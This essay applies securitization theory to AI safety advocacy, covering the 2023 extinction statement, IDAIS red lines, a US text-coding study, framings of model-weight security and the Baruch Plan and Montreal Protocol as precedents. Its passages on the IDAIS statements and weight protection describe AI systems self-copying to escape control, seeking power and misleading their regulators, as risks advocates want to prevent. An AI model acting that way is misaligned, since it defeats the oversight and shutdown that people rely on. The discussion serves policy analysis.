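# Securitization theory applied to AI safety advocacy

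## What securitization theory says

Securitization theory, a framework from international relations, explains how people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival, and so to accept measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and their colleagues at a peace research institute in Copenhagen developed it between 1989 and 1998. Other scholars call them the Copenhagen School. They wrote about the Cold War, the environment and immigration, but their theory also bears on what happens to authority, secrecy and oversight when a government starts to treat the risks of artificial intelligence as a matter of national security.

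AI safety advocacy here means the efforts of researchers, campaign groups, funders and AI companies to win measures against severe harm from advanced AI. To get these measures, some advocates describe AI as a danger to the survival of a nation or of humanity. Securitization theory offers a way to ask what other results may come with the measures.

Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory* traces the idea to a 1989 working paper by Wæver. Scholars were then arguing over whether security studies should stick to military force or also cover poverty, migration and the environment. Wæver set out to challenge two assumptions that he thought those who wanted to widen the field had kept from their opponents: that security threats exist as such before anyone talks about them, and that more security is always better.

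### Security as a speech act

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver argued that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one. He drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a speech act, an utterance that changes a state of affairs instead of describing it. For example, a person who says "I do" at a wedding gets married by saying it. Such an utterance is better judged by what it brings about than by whether it is true.

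Austin separated three aspects of an utterance: the words, what the speaker does in uttering them (warning, promising, ordering), and the effects on listeners. Suppose a minister says that a foreign power's agents threaten the nation's survival. This sounds like a report, but on Wæver's analysis the minister is also claiming "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". Whether anyone grants that right is one of the effects on listeners, which the minister does not control.

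In Wæver's view, the word "security" carries such a claim because of its history. It names the field in which states have threatened one another and defended their independence, and its logic comes from war. A state that loses its sovereignty can no longer decide anything else, so a threat to sovereignty takes priority over every other issue and calls for the greatest possible effort. Wæver draws on the Prussian war theorist Clausewitz, who argued that going to war is a political decision, but that a state at war must fight by war's own rules or lose its political aim as well. Wæver thinks the same structure can carry over into economics, the environment or culture, and he considers it a historical accident that armies have usually been the means.

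### From a claim to its acceptance

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998), in *Security*, turned this idea into a full theory. They treated security as a type of politics that can appear in military, political, economic, environmental or societal affairs. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an explainer that quotes the book at length, gives the parts of the process, which run in this order:

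1. A securitizing actor declares that something threatens the survival of a referent object, which is whatever the claim says must be protected. Often this is the state. It can also be an industry, a national identity, an animal species or the planet's climate.
2. The actor says that the danger is urgent and demands extraordinary measures, meaning actions that the normal rules would not allow, such as secrecy, emergency orders or suspended procedure.
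3. An audience accepts the claim or refuses it. The audience may be the public, or a much smaller circle of political, military or economic elites.

The declaration and the demand together make up a securitizing move, but securitization also requires acceptance. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *'Securitization' revisited*, quote the book's rule that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". A speech about extinction is therefore evidence only of a move. To show securitization, one has to find people who agreed, and rules that were set aside or could now be set aside without much protest. The book requires only that the claim gain enough resonance to make emergency measures possible. It is vague about how much resonance is enough, and with whom, and scholars have argued about the audience ever since.

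Baele and Thomson mention a favourable setting and the actor's legitimacy as factors that make a move more likely to succeed. Making a move is also risky, because the actor loses some authority if the audience rejects it.

Wæver's own example of failure is the end of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades these governments had met unwelcome change by calling it a threat to order, backed by the police and, as a last resort, allied tanks. In earlier crises, the party sacrificed its leader, the new leader called for order, and the elite fell into line. In 1989 nobody wanted to call for order. The regimes had long lacked legitimacy, so Wæver emphasizes what was new, the loss of support within the ruling circle. An observer watching only public opinion would have looked at the wrong audience. Earlier in 1989 Wæver had written that the most interesting thing about a speech act is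 that it might fail, but he concedes that the collapse still surprised him.

The theory's account of who can make a securitizing move changed between its two main texts. In 1995 Wæver held that only elites, speaking in an institutional voice, articulate security. The 1998 book, as Baele and Thomson quote it, counts lobbyists and pressure groups among the possible actors, along with political leaders, bureaucracies and governments. This matters greatly for studies of advocacy because a campaign group could hardly make a securitizing move on the earlier view but can on the later one, though it still depends on a government to suspend the government's rules.

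### The range from non-political to securitized

An issue can be non-political, politicized or securitized, and it can move between these conditions in either direction. It is non-political when the state does not deal with it and there is little public debate about it. It becomes politicized when it enters public policy, so that governments make decisions and spend money on it through normal procedures, open to public dispute. It becomes securitized when an audience has accepted it as an urgent threat to survival that normal procedures cannot handle. Desecuritization moves an issue from emergency treatment back to ordinary political debate and law.

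Advocates can present a harm of any size as a threat, a risk or an ordinary political issue. Presenting it as a threat means claiming that survival is at stake, that time is short and that someone must block the danger by whatever means work. Presenting it as a risk means asking for continuing precaution and regulation aimed at the conditions that could cause harm, without emergency powers. Olaf Corry later built a theory on this difference between threat and risk. Presenting it as an ordinary political issue means making one claim among many, which people with different interests argue over, bargain over and vote on.

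Environmental damage, one of the four cases in Wæver's chapter, shows how the theory's parts relate. When it is a political issue, regulators, producers, consumers and tax officials deal with it. During the 1980s activists began to call it a security matter, and officials followed. James Baker, US Secretary of State under the first President Bush, described environmental problems as "threats to the security of our citizens". Baker was a securitizing actor and the citizens were his referent object, whereas an ecologist might have named the planet. The possible extraordinary measures were emergency powers for the state, by analogy with war.

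The audience was partly the security establishment. Through the 1980s it distrusted the idea of environmental security, because a wider notion of security called the military's share of the money into question. After 1989 it warmed to the idea, which promised new work now that the old enemy was gone. Wæver describes the slogan catching on, but not a government setting aside its normal procedures because of it. By the theory's own test, there had been plenty of securitizing moves and a fairly willing audience, but the environment had not been securitized.

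People construct a threat when they decide together, in speech and in institutions, to handle something as a security matter. A threat constructed this way, such as pollution, can still be a real danger. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka argue that an issue's "security-ness" comes from the interaction between actor and audience and does not depend on the issue's objective features. Critical Legal Thinking compares traffic accidents with terrorism. Traffic accidents kill many more people, yet societies accept those deaths as a given, while governments have used terrorism since September 2001 to justify mass surveillance, war and the suspension of civil rights.

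Audiences can also accept a threat claim that is false. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka begin with George W. Bush, who persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein held a stock of usable weapons of mass destruction. An audience's acceptance or rejection of a claim is therefore a poor guide to whether it is true. The theory cannot settle whether advanced AI might kill very large numbers of people, and an advocate who says it might may be making a securitizing move and also be right.

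### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver generally preferred desecuritization, and the 1989 paper gave it more space than securitization. Part of his reason is that if the state and its elites have the last word on what counts as security, they can rewrite the rules while others are pressing them for change. Rulers can take control of an issue by calling it a security matter, and he sees no easy way to stop them from doing this for their own ends. He also does not think it helps for critics to reply that the rulers have misjudged what the people's security requires, because that reply still treats the issue as a security matter.

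He also distrusted the security label's effect on policy. It frames a problem as a threat that the state must defend against, which suits deliberate conflict, but most environmental damage is unintended. Richard Moss, whom Wæver quotes, warned that the centralized state bodies suited to dealing with an armed attack are mostly the wrong ones for global environmental problems. Daniel Deudney worried about nationalism, since talk of security invites people to think in terms of us and them. Wæver adds that a country looking for threats abroad tends to overlook its own share in the damage. Buzan saw the appeal of the label's great power to mobilize people, but still leaned towards treating the environment as an economic matter, so that producers and consumers would have to account for environmental costs.

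A conceptual objection underlies these. In Wæver's analysis, security means a threat with some response to it, and insecurity means a threat with no response. Most people take the two to be opposites, but in both conditions people already understand their situation as one of threat. Wæver would rather the matter not come up as a security issue at all, and adding more security measures does not achieve that. His slogan is therefore "less security, more politics!" On this view, resorting to security is a sign that normal politics has failed to deal with something.

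Wæver's model was détente, the easing of relations between the Cold War blocs. West German governments accepted the status quo in Eastern Europe in order to change it. This removed some of the threats to the communist regimes, and with them some of the excuses for treating every contact with the West as a danger. Wæver reads the long East–West negotiations over human rights as negotiations over where security ended and politics began. In his view, détente arguably softened the regimes and so helped make another kind of change possible, though he does not claim that it caused the revolutions of 1989.

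Wæver allows exceptions to this preference in his own chapter. He suggests that, for people who favour European integration, it may be better for societies to treat a threatened identity as a security matter, through culture, than for states to do so by closing borders. Some critics go further, according to Critical Legal Thinking, and hold that climate change is dire enough to need securitizing because nothing else will mobilize the resources. Roe (2012), in *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?*, objects to the assumption that security always follows one fixed logic, and Rita Floyd has proposed moral criteria for telling justified cases from unjustified ones. The dispute is about whether securitizing an issue can bring urgency and money without also bringing threat-and-defence thinking and concentrated power. Wæver doubts it because he thinks the word "security" keeps the associations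 it has built up over its history. If Roe is right that security practices can vary, Wæver's case is a warning about what often happens, and some uses of the label could still be justified.

### Security without a declaration

The Copenhagen account presents securitization as an event in which a speaker makes a demand and receives a reply. The Paris School, a group of scholars associated with Didier Bigo, holds that much of it happens without such an event. Bourbeau (2014), in *Moving Forward Together*, calls the Copenhagen account a logic of exception and the Paris one a logic of routine. For Bigo, security need not concern survival or urgency. Police, bureaucrats and other security professionals produce it through everyday decisions, often using technology. These decisions spread unease, which confirms the professionals' role as protectors.

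In *Security Practices* (2010), Balzacq, Basaran, Bigo and two colleagues accept that security is a social process but object that the Copenhagen School listens too much to professional politicians. They find that officials often justify security work without mentioning an emergency, and talk a good deal about preserving a natural order of things. Baele and Thomson give border fences, links between security databases and other databases, and new specialist institutions as examples of security practices. A rule about who may read a document, or a liaison office between two agencies, could work in the same way, even if no minister has ever said that survival is at stake.

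Routine also helps explain why emergency arrangements outlast the emergency. Many Western governments have used soldiers for counter-terrorism at home and defended this as a response to an exceptional threat. Balzacq and colleagues argue that things don't simply return to normal when the exceptional moment ends, because by then the work has changed the distinctions between police and army and between criminal and enemy.

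Bourbeau argues that the Copenhagen and Paris Schools are each weak where the other is strong. The Copenhagen School recognizes securitization only in dramatic moments, so it misses gradual growth. The Paris School has trouble explaining sudden change and offers little guidance on how to tell a security practice from ordinary administration, which makes it hard to use as a test. Bourbeau suggests that speech and routine can combine in more than one order. A speech may start the process and routine may then entrench it, or officials may first change their practice out of public view and speeches may follow to legitimize the change. In the second case, a public warning about survival cannot have started the process, however closely the policy matches the warning.

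## How AI safety advocates present AI as a security threat

Scientists, campaign groups, think tanks and AI companies have warned that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people. None of them can set aside a government's rules, so they have to persuade someone who can.

### Who speaks, and on what authority

The best-known warning came from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement about extinction, signed by many famous people. A group like this has little authority of its own, but it can rely on the authority of its signatories. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is mostly about their credentials. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the two most cited computer scientists and have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell co-wrote the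 standard textbook on AI. These scientists are credible partly because they helped build the technology they are warning about.

Several of them also speak through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior researchers from China and the West. Bengio and Russell convened the first in October 2023 with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Some signatories have political standing. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, among those who signed in 2024.

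Governments have added to Bengio's authority. He chairs a series of scientific reports requested by the countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to the advisory panel for the latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The report is a synthesis of evidence, not a campaign text, but Bengio is also a leading campaigner.

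Think tanks such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative can draw on expertise in older weapons. Its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* describes the danger as a malicious person using AI tools to design and build a dangerous pathogen. The heads of AI companies have seen systems that outsiders have not, but they also sell those systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the extinction statement.

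The groups overlap considerably. IDAIS lists Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser to the AI companies xAI and Scale AI. Zhang Ya-Qin is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Sam Bowman, a New York University professor who works at Anthropic, signed two IDAIS statements.

### What the statements claim and demand

The 2023 "Statement on AI Risk" declares that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It presents extinction as the threat but leaves open how AI would cause it, whether through a person who misuses a system or through a system that nobody can control. The referent object is unstated, but it can only be humanity. The statement calls for the risk to be made a priority but proposes no law, agency, budget or deadline.

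The comparison with nuclear war indicates how much effort the signatories wanted, but not what kind. Governments have responded to nuclear danger with both arms-control treaties and heavy secrecy, and a reader could take the statement as support for either. Hendrycks was a little more specific in the press release, where he called for guardrails and institutions to be in place before the danger arrived, and for as much effort as the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. The statement's vagueness probably helped attract signatures, since people who disagreed about causes and remedies could all sign it.

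*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) classifies the sentence as a threat-based case of macrosecuritization, which is securitization whose referent object is larger than a state. It cites the word "extinction", the call for urgent action and the other risks the sentence lists alongside AI. The classification seems right about the threat but less certain about the demand. In the Copenhagen School's account, a securitizing move includes a call for extraordinary measures, and the sentence leaves the reader to supply them, so it is perhaps best described as half of a securitizing move.

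The scientists at the dialogues have asked for much more definite things. Their Oxford statement, IDAIS (2023), includes a call for immediate shutdown procedures for unsafe AI. In Beijing they drew up IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a list of five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
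- take actions to increase its own power unduly
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to do any of these.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice, added the safety case, a quantitative argument from the developer that would convince the scientific community that a system is safe. A Shanghai statement on deception by AI systems followed in 2025. The London statement of April 2026, which Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reproduces in full, is mostly about human attackers.

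| Statement | Threat | Referent object | Main measures demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Oxford, 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Humanity | Mandatory registration, outside audits, shutdown procedures |
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | Humanity | Red lines, registration of large training runs, market access tied to global standards |
| IDAIS, Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control and malicious use | Humanity | Emergency agreements between states, safety cases, independent audits |
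| IDAIS, Shanghai, July 2025 | Systems that deceive people and escape their control | Human control and wellbeing | Mandatory safety evaluations, monitoring, red lines that states can verify |
| Tsinghua University, London, April 2026 | Criminals, terrorists and individuals with AI tools | Critical infrastructure, national security, public health | Testing before release, delayed release under a legal compact, identity checks on users |

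Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied the first three of these and call them risk-based, because the scientists describe an existential danger but ask for regulation rather than emergency powers. That label fits the audits and safety cases better than the Beijing demands, in which the scientists want governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also say that registering, monitoring and controlling every AI model above some level of capability would likely need securitization first. Scientists can therefore write in a calm tone and still ask for measures that ordinary politics might not deliver.

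The London statement shifts the emphasis from loss of control, which was central in Shanghai nine months earlier, to cyberattacks. The signatories expect attackers with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and they list national security among the things at risk. Loss of control is now one of the "broader set of risks ahead". The signatories attribute the change to advances in capabilities, writing that frontier systems can already find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. If they are right, the new language at least partly reflects changes in the technology. Security officials also find this language familiar, but the text alone cannot show how much that mattered to the drafters.

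### Threat and risk in US texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied how people in the United States turn AI into a security issue. They chose 25 texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations and experts, and the press (CNN and the *New York Times*). They then marked passages with 30 codes such as "threat", "regulation" and "adversary", taking the first codes from securitization theory and adding others after a first round of reading. They used software to count how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together, and interpreted the patterns themselves.

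To sort the texts they used the distinction between threat, risk and ordinary politics, in a version adapted from Mark Rhinard and colleagues' work on climate policy:

| | What the speaker describes | What the speaker wants done | What this justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Defence against an outside danger | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy |
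| Risk | Conditions that could lead to harm | Better governance and more resilience | Precaution, including safety margins |
| Ordinary politics | Something people can measure, adapt and govern | The most benefit, through trade-offs | Giving up some of one good to get another |

"Security" was the most common code across the whole collection, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had only 383. Writers tended to discuss rules when they described a risk and armed forces when they described an enemy. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" once, whereas "militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times.

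Two government documents show the contrast: the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings in the commission's report and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. The commission's report also referred to China 696 times. The share of "militarization" was higher still in a 2020 Congressional Research Service report, at 43.7%. Two of the 25 texts had no security language of either kind, including a State Department statement from September 2024.

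The paper's main explanation is that a defence body writes about adversaries because dealing with them is its job. The paper also considers a partisan explanation, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. It leaves this question open because there were few such references to compare and because Trump's 2020 order on AI in federal agencies leaned towards risk.

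In the technical and scientific texts, most speakers presented humanity as the referent object. Some articles that rejected talk of extinction still described global dangers to people in general. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* was an exception, as it described a threat to the "free world" from rivals such as China. Project 2025, a policy agenda from conservative think tanks, was another exception.

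This is useful evidence about how different speakers talk, but weak evidence for anything more. The study covers only 25 texts, selected by its authors, and one long government report can supply a large share of the codes. The latest texts are from 2024, so the study does not cover Trump's second term or the cyber capabilities that alarmed the scientists in London. A national security commission was always likely to score high on military codes. Most importantly, code counts can identify securitizing moves but cannot show whether any audience accepted them.

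The commission and the Congressional Research Service described AI as a matter of military rivalry in 2019 and 2020, more than two years before the extinction statement. The 2023 campaign therefore cannot have introduced threat language about AI into the US security establishment, though it may have added a new threat to those already under discussion.

### Why advocates choose security language

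The organizers of the extinction statement openly sought attention. In *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs Top Academics*, published the day the statement was released, they said they hoped to bring extinction risk "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable to discuss. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement might make it easier. Hendrycks gave the Australian broadcaster ABC a more direct reason in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*: the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". An advocate who believes the danger is real may just be reporting it, without any theory of framing in mind.

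Funding is another reason advocates present AI as a security threat. Scientists meeting in Beijing asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which would be a lot to ask for an ordinary policy concern. But advocates who convince others that the threat is urgent do not control how the money is spent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence faster. Such a programme would fund AI on security grounds, but its aim is roughly the opposite of what most safety advocates want.

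Security language also gives access to existing powers and staff. Congress may take years to create an AI regulator, but the Department of Homeland Security already has offices for cybersecurity and for weapons of mass destruction, and both have become involved in AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that getting national institutions to act is usually easier, practically and rhetorically, than starting a multilateral effort.

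None of these advocates says they appeal to national security to win support from both parties, so this motive is harder to document, but it is a reasonable inference from the record. Presidents of both parties had already made national security a goal in their orders on AI. Trump's 2019 order has a section on protecting the American advantage in the technology, and Biden's 2023 order refers to "national security dangers".

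Some people who worry about AI's dangers warn against presenting it as a security threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which also funded their study. They prefer to handle AI through risk management and eventually ordinary policymaking, because threat language can justify bypassing normal decision-making and divert resources from other needs. The IDAIS scientists wanted governments to treat AI as dangerous without treating each other's safety researchers as a threat. In Venice, they asked states to keep safety work "distinct from broader geostrategic competition" over AI capabilities.

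*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) gives a related warning from outside the movement. It compares one text each from existential-risk advocates, enthusiasts for faster AI development and critics of AI's present harms, and concludes that the first group pushes for centralized control. Its example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants an internationally coordinated halt or strict limits on AI development. One text cannot represent a whole movement, and the independent audits that the IDAIS scientists demand would spread authority more widely than a single controller would. Still, a danger that could kill everyone is a reason to let nobody opt out, which tends to favour a strong central body.

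### One demand, three threats

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model. If an advocate wants the US government to make AI companies protect their weights better, the reason she gives will affect which agencies take up the demand and what they do about it. The agencies below are likely to be involved, but others are possible.

An AI safety advocate might say that China may steal a model's weights. The referent object is then the nation, and the problem falls to agencies that deal with foreign spies and strategic goods, such as the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Commerce Department's export-control office. They can offer secret briefings, background checks on staff, hardened data centres and limits on foreign access. Export controls are already in use. *Five Eyes on AIs the future of cyber threats*, a commentary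 by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mentions controls that the US government imposed on 12 June 2026 in connection with Anthropic's latest systems. A company could satisfy this version of the advocate's demand by protecting its models from theft, even if it kept building more dangerous ones.

If an advocate instead warns that criminals or terrorists may misuse the weights, protecting them from theft is only part of the answer. Criminals don't need to steal a model if the company has published its weights or will sell them access. The referent object becomes the public and the hospitals, power grids and water systems it depends on, so Homeland Security and the police can claim a role. The remedies extend to the company's customers and release plans. The London signatories ask for identity checks, monitoring for misuse and a delay before releasing models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold.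 They consider delay especially important for open-weight models because developers cannot recall weights once they have published them.

An advocate might instead say that the system may escape by copying its weights to computers outside the company's control. Copying without human approval is the first of the Beijing red lines. Defenses against outsiders do little here, because the system is already inside, possibly with permission to run code and move files. The referent object is humanity, and the work suits technical evaluators such as CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, or a regulator with power over training. Remedies would include monitoring the system within the company, a tested way of shutting it down, and the Venice proposal that independent experts approve a safety case before a company trains a highly capable model any further.

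The remedies can conflict. Protecting a system against spies means letting as few people as possible near it, while protecting against its escape, as the Venice scientists describe it, means giving outside auditors enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to check the developer's claims. A government that has accepted only the China argument might classify the information those auditors need. All three versions support tighter security, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that a rule meant to stop China copying weights could also keep them from terrorists. An advocate who cares mainly about escape could therefore use the China argument to get tighter security, but not the outside audits that address escape.

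### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Critics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organization that monitors automated decision-making. He starts with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives do something new by drawing attention to enormous future dangers, which makes documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the technology's makers can control it.

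Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives signed a letter calling for a pause in the development of new language models, and according to Kayser-Bril none of them paused. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and a few seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months she was pushing to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on this in secret. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

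Others saw the companies' influence at the time. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the Bletchley summit, partly attributes the turn towards existential risk to US technology companies. Computer Weekly reported that more than 100 civil society organizations had called the summit a closed shop dominated by big tech.

Many signatories of the May statement had no AI products to sell, including philosophers, climate scientists, pandemic experts and professors from Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety published the statement, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic only signed it, though Kayser-Bril describes it as a letter they published. *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports that hundreds of business leaders and academics backed it. Meta's leaders did not sign, which weakens the idea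 of a common industry strategy. Hendrycks also said at the time that society needed to address immediate harms such as misinformation as well as the risk of extinction.

This answers a charge about the signatories' motives better than a charge about the statement's effects, because a company can benefit from a warning that a climate scientist sincerely signs. But a company's interest in a warning does not make it false.

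The demands in these statements are a better guide to the signatories' motives than the names are. The extinction statement contained no obligation, so an executive's signature is weak evidence of either sincerity or cynicism. The Beijing red lines, which the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed, would require developers to show that their systems are safe and to spend a third of their AI research budget on safety. Kayser-Bril's argument is strongest against companies that endorse the general warning and then oppose binding rules of this kind, and weakest against scientists who have asked for such rules since 2023.

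## Protecting humanity or protecting the nation

The 2023 extinction statement described a danger to all of humanity. Because no government represents everyone, advocates who want action have to appeal to national governments, whose security officials are used to protecting one country against others. AI safety advocates disagree about whether the warning still does any good once those officials have turned it into a warning about a rival country.

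### Why the great powers decide

*Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) extended the Copenhagen School's theory to referent objects larger than a state, such as humanity, a civilization or a political cause. In the Cold War, Western governments claimed to defend the free world and Soviet leaders claimed to defend socialism. A macrosecuritization that many governments accept can make smaller rivalries less important to them. France and West Germany, for example, had good reason to set aside their old enmity while both feared the Soviet Union.

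The Copenhagen School had long thought that most securitization happens at a middle level, between states and similar groups. Such groups can easily present each other as threats, while someone who speaks for all of humanity has trouble finding an audience. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that a nation, unlike humanity, usually has a clearly defined opponent, which strengthens its sense of identity.

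Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023 just after finishing his doctorate, tried to explain why governments so often fail to act on dangers to the whole species. He asked why the great powers have agreed that some issues, but not others, are existential threats needing extraordinary action (Belfield 2023, *Nathan Sears*). His answer starts from the fact that no world authority can declare an emergency for humanity and act on it. Action therefore depends on agreement among the great powers, by which he meant the states able to destroy humanity: the United States, Russia and China.

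Two accounts of the danger compete inside each great power. In one, the technology threatens everyone, so states should restrain themselves together; in the other, a rival threatens the nation, so the nation needs more power. Macrosecuritization fails when leaders fear the rival more than the shared danger. Sears thought that which account wins depends on how stable the balance of power is, how much influence interested domestic groups have over the government, and what leaders personally believe about the threat.

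Under Sears's definition of failure, someone with a reasonable claim to be heard must present an issue as an existential threat to humanity and propose extraordinary action to survive it. States must then fail to respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". This sets a much higher bar for success than the Copenhagen test, which requires only that an audience accept the claim. If governments agreed on emergency measures and the measures didn't work, Sears would have to count that as a failure.

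He applied the theory to ten cases:

| Sears's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Success, at least in part | Ozone hole, nuclear winter, spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons |
| Failure | International control of atomic energy, prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, climate emergency, biodiversity loss, artificial intelligence |

He studied three of them closely: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

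### Atomic energy, 1945–46

Some of the first people to warn about the atomic bomb were helping to build it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how, from 1944 onwards, scientists and policymakers looked for ways to prevent destructive uses and an arms race while still sharing the benefits of atomic energy. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before it was ready, so that talks could begin before anyone had an advantage. The two leaders decided to keep the bomb secret and have Bohr watched.

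In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck, warned that the United States could not keep its monopoly on nuclear weapons for long. They thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that any later agreement would need. In July Leo Szilard, who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, collected about 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman. It went through military channels and never reached him. Because the project was secret, these scientists could appeal only to a few officials, who were free to ignore them.

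After Hiroshima the atomic scientists could speak in public. They formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which became the Federation of American Scientists in 1946. According to the federation's *Converging Risks* (2026), the change was meant to broaden its work to preventing global catastrophes. Some heads of government already sounded much like the scientists. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, began a top-secret memorandum of 28 August 1945, reproduced by a commenter in *Wasn't Attlee wrong?*, with "The time is short". In November the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that the United Nations control atomic energy and eliminate atomic weapons from national arsenals. Public pressure can't explain the proposal, because it came before the disarmament movement had much influence with the public, as the National Institute for Public Policy's *Struggling with The Bomb*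 (2025) points out.

The proposal overstated how far leaders had accepted the claim. Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it, according to *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a scholar's summary of his own research on the bomb. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945.

The scientists' influence peaked in March 1946 with the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which owed much to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. The report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. No country would then have an innocent reason to run such a plant, so inspectors could treat the discovery of one as sufficient warning without having to work out whether its purpose was peaceful.

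Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan. Baruch took his closest advisers from banking and mining, and he added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN's new atomic energy commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", words that *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) uses as an epigraph. Baruch was speaking for humanity, but his plan let the United States keep its monopoly on the bomb until the last stage, when the controls were working.

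Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss controls afterward, and the veto would stay. Either order left one side exposed while it waited for the other. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks. At the end of December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

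At home the scientists won a partial victory in August 1946, when Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission, though the same law imposed strict secrecy. From then on, a scientist who wanted to influence weapons policy from the inside needed a security clearance to see the relevant facts. Oppenheimer had one until 1954, when the government revoked it, partly because he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller, who had campaigned for the bomb, kept his clearance for decades.

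### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. The public could now picture the damage as a hole, and people had a personal reason to worry because more ultraviolet light means more skin cancer.

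DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted regulation for years, but in 1986 it supported international limits. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the next year. At first it required them to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments required a full phase-out. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and it gave poorer countries ten extra years and later a fund to pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

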